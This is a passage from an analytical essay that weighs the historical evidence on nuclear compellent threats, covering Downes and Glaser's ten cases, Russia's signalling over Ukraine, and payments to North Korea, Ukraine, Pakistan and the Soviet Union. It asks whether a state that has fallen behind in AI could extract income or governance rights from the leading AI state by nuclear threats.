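The studies disagree partly because some of them use data on crises, many of which involved no threat. Beardsley and Asal, Kroenig, and Fanlo and Sukin all draw on the International Crisis Behavior database. Sechser and Fuhrmann report that about 85% of the crises in it involved no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers to the Congo to rescue hostages, and Moscow denounced the operation. The database records an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although Washington had demanded nothing from Moscow. It also records the 1991 Gulf War as an American victory, although the United States won by fighting after its ultimatum failed.

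Kroenig replied on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that the database has held up over time and that the finding survives many statistical checks. That is a fair defence of the finding that states with larger arsenals tend to prevail, but it does not show whether they prevailed by making threats.

Owning nuclear weapons is also different from threatening to use them. Downes and Glaser searched the three main datasets for demands that a government had backed with a nuclear threat. They found such demands in 12% of Sechser and Fuhrmann's cases with a nuclear-armed challenger, 17% of Kroenig's cases and 6% of Beardsley and Asal's. Beardsley and Asal would answer that an arsenal influences an opponent even when nobody mentions it. That may be so, but the laggard in the letter does mention its arsenal, while the statistics come mostly from disputes in which nobody mentioned one.

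The size of the demand also matters, since small demands should succeed more often than large ones. Sechser and Fuhrmann's main measure only separates demands about territory or leadership from all others. They point out that the United States could not get North Korea to return the captured ship *Pueblo* in 1968, or Iran to free the American embassy hostages in 1979, although either target could have complied with little material loss. They take this as evidence that nuclear weapons add little to the chance of success even when the demand is easy to meet. But complying can do a government serious political harm even when the material loss is small, as it surely would have for Iran's new revolutionary government.

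The hardest problem is the *selection effect*, a distortion that arises because we observe only the cases the parties chose to enter. Suppose a nuclear state and a non-nuclear state have 100 disputes each. The nuclear state's rivals give way without being threatened in 60, so it makes threats only in the 40 hardest disputes and succeeds in 8. The non-nuclear state's rivals give way without being threatened in 25, so it makes threats in the other 75 and succeeds in 24. The recorded success rates are 20% and 32%, as in the real data. Yet if we include the disputes settled without a threat, the nuclear state got its way 68 times and the non-nuclear state 49 times.

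Sechser and Fuhrmann tested for this distortion. If nuclear states saved their threats for the hardest disputes, their demands should concern territory or leadership more often than those of non-nuclear states, but only 51% did, compared with 72% for non-nuclear states. They also found no hidden nuclear advantage when they analysed high-stakes and low-stakes disputes separately, or when they used a model that estimated together whether a state would make a threat and whether the threat would work. These checks are more reassuring about visible disputes than about quiet concessions, which leave little trace in any dataset.

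Downes and Glaser doubt that many quiet concessions to nuclear weapons exist. A concession large enough to be worth a nuclear threat would be easy to notice, and they know of none. The target would also have good reason to wait for a threat before conceding, because the threat might never come, and if it did, the target would normally still have time to give in. Their argument seems right for the demands at issue here, since historians would be unlikely to overlook a state that had started giving a rival a tenth of a major industry's income.

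### Ten nuclear threats

Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, argue that the whole debate is flawed because it neglects selection effects. They examine only nuclear compellent threats, whether open or tacit. Their January 2024 draft lists ten such threats in nine cases since 1945 and counts three as successes.

The draft also lists twenty well-known incidents that do not qualify. In many of them the threat was deterrent, as in the American warnings to China over Taiwan in the 1950s. Others involved no nuclear threat. President Eisenhower later claimed that a nuclear threat had brought China to terms in the Korean War in 1953, but Downes and Glaser find that none of the ways Washington supposedly delivered it stands up to scrutiny.

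| Year | Who threatened whom | Demand | Nuclear threat | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | United States, Japan | Surrender unconditionally | Warning of more atomic bombs after Hiroshima | Success |
| 1956 | Soviet Union, Britain and France | Withdraw from the Suez Canal area | Letters mentioning attack by "rocket weapons" | Failure; the targets withdrew for other reasons |
| 1958 | Soviet Union, the Western powers | Leave West Berlin | Nuclear tests; nuclear missiles sent to East Germany | Failure |
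| 1961 | Soviet Union, the Western powers | Leave West Berlin | About fifty nuclear tests | Failure |
| 1962 | United States, Soviet Union | Remove the missiles from Cuba | Nuclear forces on high alert | Success, with concessions in return |
| 1969 (June) | Soviet Union, China | Return to border talks | Bombers practise attacks on models of Chinese nuclear sites | Failure |
| 1969 (August) | Soviet Union, China | Return to border talks | Moscow asks other governments how they would react to a strike | Success |
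| 1969 (October) | United States, Soviet Union and North Vietnam | End the Vietnam War | Worldwide nuclear alert | Failure; the targets did not grasp its purpose |
| 1973 | United States, Egypt | Withdraw a request for American and Soviet troops | Hint at the danger of two nuclear powers clashing in Egypt | Failure; Egypt very likely complied for other reasons |
| 2001–02 | India, Pakistan | Stop supporting terrorist groups and hand over twenty suspects | Nuclear-capable missiles moved and tested | Failure after minor concessions |

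Several of the failures illustrate problems that Schelling described. Over Berlin, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev set deadlines, extended them and finally cancelled them, which showed the Western powers that they could safely wait. President Nixon's alert in October 1969 was meant to make Moscow press North Vietnam for a settlement, but Soviet officials saw only unusual American military activity and had to guess its purpose. Because Nixon also wanted to hide the alert from the American public, he kept it so limited that it looked like a bluff.

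Downes and Glaser sort the ten threats by whether the target could anticipate a nuclear threat. In the *selection* pathway, both governments know about the arsenals from the start and repeatedly decide whether to stay in the dispute. Those that would yield to a larger arsenal have already left by the time anyone makes a nuclear threat. Each side's conduct during the crisis therefore predicts who will win better than the size of the arsenals does.

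On the *surprise* pathway, the target has not yet taken nuclear weapons into account because it did not expect them to play a part, so a large nuclear advantage should help the state making the threat. Downes and Glaser put Japan, Suez and Egypt on this pathway and treat Cuba as a mixture of the two pathways. Two of these four threats worked, compared with one of the other six.

An AI laggard would probably be on the selection pathway, because a nuclear threat that followed years of argument over chips would not surprise the leading state's government. Even if it did, a laggard facing the United States would lack the large nuclear advantage that makes surprise useful.

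### What the three successes show about nuclear pressure

On 26 July 1945 the United States and Britain demanded Japan's unconditional surrender and threatened "prompt and utter destruction" without saying how. Japanese leaders did not know the atomic bomb existed. On 6 August an American bomber destroyed Hiroshima, killing at least 70,000 people in the initial blast, and President Truman promised more such attacks until Japan gave in. Three days later the United States dropped a second bomb on Nagasaki and the Soviet Union invaded Japanese-held Manchuria. Japan accepted the terms on 15 August.

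Historians still disagree about whether the bombs or the Soviet invasion did more to end the war. According to the historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, cited by Downes and Glaser, most of the Japanese cabinet expected further atomic attacks by 7 August, but the ministers remained divided until Emperor Hirohito intervened. A threat that they fully believed, from a state that had just used an atomic bomb, was therefore not enough to make them agree. Downes and Glaser reasonably conclude that the threat played at least a significant part in ending the war.

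Very little of the Japanese case would carry over to AI. Japan was already losing a long war and could not strike back, so the United States could destroy one city at a time until Japan complied. A lagging state could not do this to a nuclear-armed leader. After the surrender, Allied troops occupied Japan, so the victors did not have to rely on a Japanese promise.

The Cuban missile crisis is a better comparison, because each side could do the other terrible harm. Khrushchev had expected to have the missiles working before Washington found them. American forces raised their alert level on 22 October 1962 and again on the night of 24 October. The second alert is the nuclear threat in the table, but by the next morning, before news of it reached Moscow, Khrushchev had concluded that the missiles could not stay in Cuba without a war.

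Khrushchev seems to have most feared an American invasion of Cuba that would turn into a nuclear war, whatever either government intended. This is much closer to brinkmanship than to the deliberate attack threatened in the letter. The danger also depended on the conventional forces the United States had assembled near Cuba. A state that had fallen behind economically might have no comparable way to create it.

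The second alert may have affected the terms of the settlement. When Khrushchev learned of it, he offered to remove the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba. When no attack came, he also asked the United States to remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Kennedy gave the promise in public and agreed in private to remove the Jupiters. Downes and Glaser therefore think that both leaders partly succeeded and both made concessions.

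In the Cuban missile crisis, the best-known success of nuclear compellence, the state making the demand also made a concession. A state that had fallen behind in AI might offer something too, such as limits on its own weapons, but the more it offered, the more its demand would resemble an ordinary trade. Washington kept its promise to remove missiles from Turkey private, which spared it some embarrassment. The leading AI state could hide a small payment in the same way, but it could not hide the transfer of a tenth of its AI income.

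The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union in 1962, and writers disagree about how much this mattered. Kroenig's theory would count it as an advantage. Ruiz and Preble (2026) reply in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter* that Kennedy saw no use in this superiority at the moment of greatest danger. Downes and Glaser think his fear of nuclear retaliation largely cancelled the advantage, since the damage to American cities would have far exceeded anything at stake in Cuba. If so, a modest number of surviving warheads can greatly weaken the coercive power of a larger arsenal. That helps a state that has fallen behind in AI defend itself, but it would equally help a nuclear-armed AI leader refuse that state's demands.

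The third success began on 2 March 1969, when Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, an island in the river between the two countries, and killed about thirty soldiers. Moscow first made nuclear threats to deter further attacks. When China ignored its offers to reopen talks on the border, Moscow began using the threats to press China to negotiate. In June, Soviet bombers practised attacks on models of Chinese nuclear sites. The Chinese leader, Mao Zedong, took little notice because he thought Moscow did not care much about the border.

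In August, Soviet diplomats started asking other governments how they would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. The director of the CIA told reporters about the inquiries on 27 August. On the same day the Chinese leadership ordered plans for a large-scale evacuation of the big cities, and residents began digging shelters. The two prime ministers met at Beijing airport on 11 September, but China still expected a surprise attack. It formally agreed to unconditional talks on 7 October, dropping its demand that Moscow first admit the old border treaties were unequal.

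The timing and the war preparations make it hard to deny that the threat had an effect. But the political scientist Hyun-Binn Cho argues that China learned during the crisis that Nixon wanted better relations, and saw border talks as a way to bring Washington closer. Downes and Glaser reply that Cho has no direct evidence from Mao's inner circle and also accepts that the August threat had an immediate impact. China could have had both motives, but fear of attack explains the evacuations much better than diplomacy does.

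Moscow was quite possibly bluffing. George Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century*, quotes the analyst Michael Gerson's conclusion that there is no available evidence that Soviet leaders seriously considered a strike. This weakens the claim that a threat works only if carrying it out would be rational. But the circumstances were unusually favourable to the threat. Soviet leaders believed that they could destroy China's small arsenal in a first strike, so China had reason to fear an attack that the Soviet Union might survive nearly unharmed.

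Moscow's threat got it a meeting with China. In the talks, China refused to compromise, and the Soviet side made most of the concessions. Sechser and Fuhrmann call the success "feeble" for this reason. Downes and Glaser reply that the threat demanded only talks and that Moscow stopped making it once China agreed to them. Both descriptions are accurate. A nuclear crisis might similarly get the state that is behind into negotiations over AI, since the leader gives up little by attending, but Moscow's experience gives no reason to expect the leader to make concessions there.

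### Demands that nobody has made

None of the ten threats came with a demand for a continuing payment or a governance right. In most cases, the threatening state wanted the target to do something once: surrender, withdraw forces, remove missiles or come to a meeting. Sechser and Fuhrmann's data include roughly fifty demands by nuclear-armed states, most made without a nuclear threat, and none of them was for money.

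A few demands resembled a yearly payment or a right of inspection, and they had poor results. In 2002 India demanded that Pakistan end its support for terrorist groups. No single act could satisfy this demand, because Pakistan also had to avoid resuming support later. President Musharraf made superficial concessions while 800,000 Indian troops stood at the border, but soon reversed them. In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy demanded that the missiles be removed under the supervision of United Nations observers. Fidel Castro refused to admit the observers, and the United States settled for checking the departing ships at sea.

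The demand that Iraq readmit weapons inspectors is the closest thing to a governance right in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data. Iraq complied with an American threat in 1997, but in 1998 the United States and Britain had to repeat the demand, and it failed. Nobody threatened Iraq with nuclear weapons over the inspectors, and three examples prove very little. But all three turned out as the commitment problem would lead us to expect, because the target conceded least where compliance had to last or where it had to let outsiders in.

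The 30% success rate should not be used to estimate the laggard's chances. If the ten threats had been independent trials with the same chance of success, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. They were not independent, since the Soviet Union made five of them and two belonged to the same crisis. Reclassifying one case moves the rate by ten percentage points, and the verdict on China in 1969 is disputed. Leaving out Japan and Egypt, which had no nuclear weapons, gives two successes in eight.

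Governments also choose which threats to make. Downes and Glaser accept that states may avoid threatening opponents who look determined, which would make the observed success rate too high. The absence of nuclear demands for money might be an extreme case of this, if governments considered such demands and saw that they were hopeless. Or perhaps no nuclear state has yet had a rival whose new wealth was worth the danger. We can't tell which explanation is right from the record, because it contains no such demands whose success we could measure.

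Ten cases are enough to refute the claim that nuclear compellence never works, since China's behaviour in the autumn of 1969 is very hard to explain without the Soviet threat. But in all three successes the state making the threat had a far larger arsenal than its target, which should worry a state that is behind in AI. The Soviet Union failed over Berlin in 1958 and 1961, when the United States had a vastly superior nuclear force, and over Suez, when Moscow could not yet deliver the attack it threatened.

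Three successes are too few to show that having the larger arsenal caused them. Soviet nuclear superiority over China achieved nothing for months, until Moscow convinced Mao that it cared about the dispute. Still, Russia's arsenal today only matches the American one, and China's is much smaller. Neither country could point to an earlier nuclear compellent threat that succeeded when the state making it lacked a larger arsenal than its target's.

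### Russia since 2022

Russia's nuclear threats during its war in Ukraine are the most recent and by far the most plentiful evidence. Russia is also the state that best fits the description of an AI laggard. Peace Research Center Prague's *Chronological tracing of nuclear signalling between Russia and NATO during Ukraine war* (2025), a working paper written with the German institute SWP, codes more than 400 nuclear-related statements and actions by Russia, Belarus and NATO members from autumn 2021 to January 2025. Most of the Russian ones were warnings that the war might slip out of control rather than explicit threats. Brinkmanship relies on this kind of danger.

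The number of threats depends heavily on who is counting. Voice of America, the US state broadcaster, counted 135 Russian nuclear threats between February 2022 and December 2024, and Perkovich thinks only one was serious. To judge a statement, Perkovich asks whether it came from the leader who can order a launch, whether it contained a clear demand, whether the state's losses met its own criteria for nuclear use, and whether the state needed to act soon. Physical steps are more worrying if they are secret, rare and better suited to an attack than to protecting the weapons.

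The serious threat came in September and October 2022, when Russian forces were retreating in the Kharkiv and Kherson regions. President Putin promised to use all available weapons to defend Russian territory and said he was not bluffing. American intelligence put the chance of nuclear use at up to 50% if the Russian lines collapsed and control of Crimea came into doubt. *What We Know And What We Don’t Know About The Fall Crisis* (Kühn, 2026) gives the American estimate as "fifty percent or higher". Ukraine retook the city of Kherson that November, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons. *The Fall Crisis of 2022* (Kühn, 2025) concludes that the evidence does not yet show why Russia didn't use them.

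Even this threat was mostly an attempt to hold territory and stop a Ukrainian advance, although Putin extended it to land that Russia had only just seized, so the Ukrainian government could fairly call it aggression. The episode suggests that a state facing a major military defeat can make others take its nuclear threats seriously. A laggard that only wants a larger income faces no such defeat.

The clearest achievement of Russia's nuclear threats was probably helping to keep NATO forces out of the war in Ukraine. ICDS's *Russia’s Nuclear Signalling Problem* (2026), from an Estonian research centre, says the threats contributed to keeping them out. IAI's *Securing Ukraine after the War* (2026) compares the war with NATO's 1999 bombing of Serbia, which had no nuclear weapons, but acknowledges that nobody can know what NATO would have done against a non-nuclear Russia. CSIS's *The Long Shadow*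 suggests that NATO may never have been willing to send troops. The comparison with Serbia makes some deterrent effect likely, though even without nuclear weapons Russia would have been a far more dangerous opponent than Serbia.

The threats had a weaker effect on Western arms deliveries. Tõnis Idarand finds in *For as Long as It Works* (2025) that fear of escalation influenced which weapons Ukraine received, when they arrived and on what conditions. It did not stop the eventual delivery of most of the systems once expected to change the war, including tanks, fighter jets, cruise missiles and short-range ballistic missiles. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia only intimidates with nuclear weapons* blames part of the delay on "red lines" that Western governments drew for themselves. As Ohnishi's analysis would suggest, withholding a new type of weapon looks like successful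 deterrence while it lasts. Any attempt to compel the West to end its aid altogether failed.

Economic sanctions are the closest case to the laggard's problem, because they cut Russia off from advanced AI chips. On 27 February 2022 Putin ordered Russia's nuclear forces into a "special regime of combat duty" and cited the new sanctions as one of the reasons. Idarand reports no evidence that Russia's nuclear posture actually changed and says that a nuclear threat in response to sanctions clearly lacked credibility. The United States and its allies saw no need to respond. Putin did not set a deadline or say outright that Russia would use nuclear weapons unless the sanctions ended, so this was at most a very vague attempt at compellence. Still, nearly five years later Russia has not regained access to the chips.

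Russia's threats also became less effective with repetition. ICDS describes ambiguity as a "wasting asset" because each time Moscow warned of disaster and then did nothing, Western governments learned more about what it would tolerate. They were much less cautious by 2024 than in 2022, and Ukrainian strikes on Crimea and Russia itself did not bring the response Moscow had implied. In *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater* (2026), Igor Desyatnikov similarly argues that the threats limited American aid under President Biden but had failed to intimidate President Trump by late October 2025.

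This learning is also dangerous, because a government that has heard many empty warnings may ignore a real one. A laggard could try to restore the fear by visibly moving its warheads, which Moscow has mostly avoided, according to ICDS. But the laggard would then run a higher risk for the same money. To collect a yearly payment, it would need a threat that frightened the leader for decades, and Russia's threats lost much of their force within about two years.

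## Nuclear-armed states that were paid, outgrown or given a seat

Russia's nuclear threats have not earned it any money. Other states have received fuel, cash or technology from richer ones partly because of nuclear weapons that they had or might build, but they seldom had to convince anyone that they would launch a nuclear attack. A state can be paid not to build weapons, or to hand over those it has. It can also profit if richer governments worry about who would get its warheads after a collapse. The laggard's letter instead relies on a threat to use nuclear weapons.

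| Case | What the state obtained | What it gave | Why the other side agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1994 | Fuel oil and a promise of two reactors | A freeze on plutonium production | To prevent a new nuclear arsenal |
| Ukraine, 1994 | Reactor fuel, dismantling aid, security assurances | The warheads on its soil | To leave Russia as the only post-Soviet nuclear state |
| Pakistan, since 2001 | American aid and IMF loans | Help in Afghanistan, economic reforms | Afghanistan, and some fear of collapse |
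| Soviet Union, 1990–91 | German money, Western credits | Consent to German unity, troop withdrawals | To secure unity and support reform |
| India, 2008 | Civil nuclear trade | Inspections of civilian reactors | To gain a partner and a market |

### Fuel oil for North Korea

North Korea traded nuclear restraint for aid before it had tested a bomb. Volpe (2017) recounts in *The Unraveling of North Korea's Proliferation Blackmail Strategy* that in the early 1990s, after losing its Soviet patron, North Korea threatened to produce plutonium for weapons unless Washington provided energy aid.

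Under the *Agreed Framework* (1994), North Korea had to freeze its plutonium-producing reactors within a month and let international inspectors monitor the freeze. In return it would get 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year and, by a target date of 2003, two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making weapons. The agreement left the hardest steps until later. North Korea did not have to account fully for its past nuclear work until much of the light-water reactor project was built, or finish dismantling its old reactors until the new ones were complete.

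The payments were modest. *Foreign Assistance to North Korea* (Manyin and Nikitin, 2009) puts American spending on the fuel oil and its administration at $403.7 million, or about $50 million a year. The reactors were a larger benefit, with a budget that Nuclear Engineering International reported as $4.6 billion. South Korea was paying 70% of that and Japan was contributing $1 billion.

North Korea obtained this by threatening to make nuclear weapons, not to use them, and it had reactors to bargain with. The Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor site in June 1994. North Korea may have had enough plutonium for a bomb or two by then, but its artillery near Seoul was the more obvious reason for Washington to hesitate.

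The bargain held for eight years. KEDO, the international consortium set up to carry out the deal, suspended fuel oil shipments in late 2002 after reports that North Korea was secretly enriching uranium. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and restarted the frozen plant. KEDO ended the reactor project in May 2006, and North Korea tested its first bomb that October.

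Some analysts blame Washington. The National Committee on North Korea's *The U.S., North Korea, and Nuclear Diplomacy* describes their view that the regime wanted normal relations and that the American decision of 2002 wasted the chance. Volpe stresses that the 1994 deal also protected the nuclear programme while it was vulnerable, and left room for missile and uranium work at undeclared sites. Both accounts may be right. Each government had kept a way out of the deal and could cite the other's delay as a reason to use it.

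Volpe's explanation of why the leverage faded is more useful to the state that has fallen behind. *Proliferation Persuasion* (Volpe 2015), a study of states that bargain with the ability to build a bomb, finds a version of the assurance dilemma that Pauly describes, in which strengthening a threat weakens the promise that comes with it. A state's position is best when it has only just learned to make bomb material, because the threat is already believable and the state can still stop easily. Once North Korea had a stock of plutonium and a tested weapon, giving them up would have been politically difficult at home.

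The later payments roughly fit this pattern. Between 2007 and 2009 the United States spent $146 million on fuel oil and $20 million on disabling the plutonium plant, about two-fifths of the earlier sum. A 2012 deal that exchanged food aid for a moratorium on tests collapsed within weeks, when North Korea launched a satellite. By 2019 North Korea had dozens of warheads, and missiles that might reach America. In Hanoi that year it offered to close the same site in return for sanctions relief, and President Trump walked away. But Washington also had more reason to distrust North Korea each time, and that alone might explain the worsening terms.

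A laggard such as Russia or China is far past the point that Volpe identifies. It already has nuclear weapons, so it cannot offer a promise not to build its first. It could offer to cut its arsenal, but each cut would leave it with less to bargain with, and less to threaten with if the leader stopped paying.

### Ukraine's warheads

Ukraine gave up a nuclear arsenal in return for compensation. When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 strategic and 2,500 shorter-range warheads were on Ukrainian soil, according to *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer 2011). Ukraine's 176 long-range missiles were designed to hit the United States. Yet Pifer, a former American ambassador to Kyiv, writes that nobody in Washington seriously feared that Ukraine would carry out or even threaten a nuclear attack.

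One reason was that Ukraine did not fully control the weapons. A missile launch required orders from both the Russian rocket forces and the Ukrainian president, although American officials thought Ukraine might be able to gain sole control. In the autumn of 1993 they discovered that only Ukrainian troops were guarding the stored warheads. Russia had removed the firing devices as a precaution.

Ukrainian officials had also looked into keeping some of the weapons. Their rocket officers advised that the warheads would last no more than 10 to 15 years, that Ukraine had no test site, and that the necessary industry would cost billions of dollars. The government privately decided that it could not afford to keep the weapons, but it never published the review, perhaps because doing so would have weakened its position in bargaining over what it would receive for them.

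In the *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994), Ukraine agreed to send the nuclear warheads on its territory to Russia for dismantling, and Russia agreed to supply reactor fuel in return for their uranium. In the first ten months, Ukraine would hand over at least 200 warheads and Russia would provide 100 tons of fuel. The United States advanced Russia $60 million to start the exchange and promised Ukraine at least $175 million for dismantling. Deseret News' *3-Way Pact Sets Stage for Ukraine Disarmament* reported an official estimate that Ukraine's share of the uranium was worth about $1 billion. By April 1996, American dismantling aid notified for Ukraine had reached almost $400 million, according to Atomic Archive's *The US-Russia-Ukraine Trilateral Statement and Annex*.

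Russia also promised compensation for the shorter-range warheads it had removed in 1992, probably by writing off some of Ukraine's gas debt. President Yeltsin made this promise in a private letter because Moscow feared other former Soviet republics would demand the same.

The exchange of warheads for fuel went well, and the last warhead left Ukraine by June 1996. Russia and the United States also promised to respect Ukraine's borders, but American officials had insisted that the word "guarantee" in the Ukrainian and Russian texts meant only "assurance". During the exchange, Ukraine could hold back warheads if the fuel didn't arrive, but it had nothing left to withhold when Russia broke its promise by seizing Crimea in 2014 and launching a full invasion in 2022. It is uncertain whether keeping the warheads would have protected Ukraine, given how little control it had over them.

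Russia earned more from old weapons than Ukraine did. Over twenty years it sold the United States fuel made from 500 tons of weapons uranium, which for years provided about a tenth of American electricity, according to Russia Matters. Officials in 1994 valued the uranium of all the post-Soviet states at $12 billion, or about $600 million a year over twenty years. The United States paid roughly market prices, and the deal required no threats.

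### Is Pakistan too dangerous to let fail?

Pakistan first tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and has needed repeated financial rescues since. *An Unworthy Ally* (2015) counts more than $30 billion in American transfers after 2002, or over $2 billion a year. American officials defended the money partly by arguing that without it the Pakistani state might collapse and its weapons might fall into hostile hands. The essay rejects this reasoning. Lieven (2002), in *The Pressures on Pakistan*, had called Pakistan's survival a vital American interest that outweighed all others there.

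Observers give the same explanation whenever the International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to Pakistan. The Wire's *High Stakes Nuclear Poker* reports that many analysts attributed the IMF's May 2025 payments to concern about the country's nuclear arsenal. According to GZERO Media's *Even if Pakistan defaults, its larger challenges remain*, many Pakistani leaders think their country is too big to fail because of its size, location and nuclear weapons, so they have put off building a sounder economy.

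Fear of collapse avoids the credibility problem. Nobody has to believe that Pakistan's government would choose a nuclear war, because it could lose control of its warheads against its will. But the government can hardly increase this danger on purpose without endangering itself, and paying it does not remove the danger.

It is unclear how much of the money this fear explains. The United States cut off most aid in 1990 because of Pakistan's nuclear programme, and large payments resumed only after September 2001, when American forces needed routes into Afghanistan. In 2018 the Trump administration suspended most security aid, although Pakistan's arsenal was larger than ever. The IMF had lent to Pakistan more than a dozen times before the 1998 tests, and it has lent far more to Argentina, which has no nuclear weapons. Harvard's Belfer Center (2026) points out that Pakistan is also the world's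 fifth most populous country and lies where South, Central and West Asia meet. These would be reasons to rescue it even if it had no nuclear weapons.

The IMF and Pakistan's government both denied that their 2023 loan talks covered the nuclear programme, according to The Diplomat's *Pakistan Says It Will Not Discuss Its Nuclear Program With the IMF* (2023). The denials are weak evidence that the warheads had no influence, because lenders could have worried about them without raising them.

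In the summer of 1998, some investors bought Russian debt on the theory that the country was "too nuclear to fail". The IMF and other lenders put together a package of about $22 billion in July, but Russia received only a fraction of it and defaulted in August. Russia had one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, but that was evidently not enough to secure a full rescue.

A laggard impoverished by AI might still collect some money this way. But the leader would be paying for stability, so it would have reason to pay for guards, locks and perhaps food. It would not have to pay more as it grew richer.

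### Signals aimed at a patron

A state can also direct its nuclear signals at an ally, letting the ally see it prepare its weapons in the hope that the ally will step in before the state uses them. Downes and Glaser call such threats "catalytic". They leave two possible cases, Israel in 1973 and Pakistan in 1990, off their list of nuclear compellent threats because the signals were meant for the United States, not the enemy.

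Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973 and at first made rapid gains. By some accounts, Israel readied its nuclear-capable Jericho missiles in a way that American intelligence would notice, and this helped persuade President Nixon to order the arms airlift that began a week after the attack. In a 2013 study, Elbridge Colby and colleagues concluded that Washington probably noticed some activity around the missiles, but they found little sign that it affected American decisions much. The Soviet Union was already resupplying Egypt and Syria by air, which gave Nixon enough reason to order the airlift.

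The Pakistani case is even less clear. During a crisis with India over Kashmir in the spring of 1990, Pakistan reportedly took steps to prepare a nuclear weapon, though American diplomats in the region at the time later disputed the reports. President Bush sent his deputy national security adviser, Robert Gates, to calm both sides. If Pakistan was signalling, it got a mediator but little support. Gates warned its leaders that they would lose a war and should not expect American help, and the United States cut off aid in October.

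Neither state asked for a share of anyone's wealth, and both dealt with a government that already had some stake in their survival. Britain and France could make a similar appeal to Washington if an enemy attacked them, but Russia could not. Even an ally would have trouble turning a plea for rescue into a claim on AI income.

### The Soviet Union's peaceful decline

The Soviet Union is the only nuclear superpower to have fallen behind a rival economically and then collapsed. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated its output at about 43% of America's in 1973 and 34% in 1990, although Soviet output grew by nearly a third in between. Its arsenal did not shrink along with its share. According to Pifer, it still deployed more than 10,000 strategic warheads in 1990, as the United States did, and had perhaps 30,000 warheads of all kinds.

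By the spring of 1990 the Soviet government badly needed money. It asked West Germany for credit, and Bonn guaranteed a loan of 5 billion marks. In September Mikhail Gorbachev pressed Chancellor Helmut Kohl for much more and got 12 billion marks plus an interest-free loan of 3 billion, together worth nearly $10 billion. A rich state had paid a declining nuclear-armed one, but Gorbachev did not need to invoke nuclear weapons to get the money. In exchange he offered to withdraw several hundred thousand Soviet troops from East Germany and to accept German unity, which the Soviet Union, as one of the victors of 1945, had a legal right to refuse.

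Gorbachev got less help once he had less to offer in return. In July 1991 he went to the G7 summit in London to seek help with economic reform. He complained to President Bush that the West had found $100 billion for the Gulf War but could not find the money to transform the Soviet Union. The G7 offered technical advice and a special association with the IMF. The United States had also guaranteed about $2.5 billion in loans for food purchases. Late that year, as the Soviet state fell apart, Congress set aside $400 million to help secure and dismantle its weapons. Fear of collapse brought in some money, but much less than Germany had paid for the troop withdrawal.

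Moscow never demanded Western money under nuclear threat. It wanted loans, investment and membership of Western institutions, and a threat would have put all of them at risk. Gorbachev had also made reducing nuclear danger central to his foreign policy, and he signed a treaty cutting strategic weapons two weeks after the London summit. Above all, the danger to the Soviet state came from inside, and warheads were useless against Lithuanian demonstrators, empty shops or Boris Yeltsin's government in the Russian republic. The hardliners who detained Gorbachev in August 1991 briefly controlled the nuclear launch system and made no nuclear demand of the West, though their coup lasted only three days.

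The Soviet case gives some support to the claim that a nuclear arsenal cannot deter peaceful dominance. Despite its warheads and its ability to strike back, the Soviet Union lost its allies, its economic standing and finally its existence. This happened without an invasion, and the West did nothing that Moscow could plausibly have answered with a nuclear attack.

But Moscow never tried to prevent it by nuclear threats, so the case is not evidence that such threats would have failed. The failures of central planning, the fall in oil prices in 1986, Gorbachev's reforms and the national movements in the republics also explain far more of the collapse than American growth does. The gap between the two economies had widened slowly, with American output rising from about 2.3 to 2.9 times the Soviet level in seventeen years. A government whose rival pulled ahead by that much in a year or two might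 be much more frightened.

Moscow's arsenal may even have made decline easier to accept. A state that nobody dares to invade can give up a buffer of allied countries with less fear. If that was part of Moscow's reasoning, a secure deterrent makes a state that has fallen behind safer and therefore less desperate. It would lose that reassurance if the leading state's AI threatened the deterrent.

### Who got a seat, and why

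The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council all have nuclear weapons, and each can veto the Council's decisions. They were given their seats and the veto as the main victors of the Second World War, not because of their weapons. Governments signed the UN Charter on 26 June 1945, and the United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July. The Soviet Union, Britain, France and China tested theirs between 1949 and 1964.

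China is a partial exception, since the government in Taiwan held China's United Nations seat until 1971, seven years after the communist government in Beijing tested its first bomb. The political scientists Anderson, Debs and Monteiro argue that acquiring nuclear weapons can win a state concessions without any threat, and they cite Washington's later recognition of Beijing as an example. Downes and Glaser reply that the United States had other motives, such as isolating the Soviet Union, and that the argument's three other examples involve concessions from allies. The seat fits the theory poorly, because the General Assembly gave it to Beijing over American objections, with the votes of many states that China's bomb did not threaten.

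Israel, India, Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa have all built nuclear weapons since then, and South Africa later dismantled its own. None of them has a permanent seat, although India has sought one for decades. Japan and Germany, which have no nuclear weapons, have also sought seats without success.

India did win a valuable exception in September 2008, when the main exporters of nuclear technology let it buy reactors and fuel for civilian use. India had never joined the NPT, and the exporters had formed a suppliers' group after its first test in 1974, largely to stop such transfers. India kept its weapons, but agreed to open 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspection and to continue its moratorium on tests. The American government had pushed hard for the exception because it wanted India as a partner in Asia, with China in mind, and American companies hoped for orders.

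Pakistan asked for a nuclear deal like India's, and the Bush administration refused. Both countries had tested weapons in 1998 and both were outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so their arsenals cannot explain the different answers. India had a larger economy, more to offer against China and a far better record of controlling nuclear exports, whereas Pakistan's leading nuclear scientist, A. Q. Khan, had sold bomb technology abroad. India's weapons had also caused the problem that the deal solved, because India could have bought reactors all along if it had joined the treaty without them.

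A state can also lose its seat. The G7 became the G8 when it admitted Russia in the late 1990s, partly to encourage reform and to make NATO's expansion easier for Russia to accept. The other members suspended Russia in 2014 over Crimea, despite its nuclear weapons. But Russia's seat on the Security Council is secure, because amending the UN Charter requires the consent of every permanent member. A laggard that obtained a vote over AI would therefore also want a veto over its own removal, and the leader would be less willing to grant that veto than the vote.

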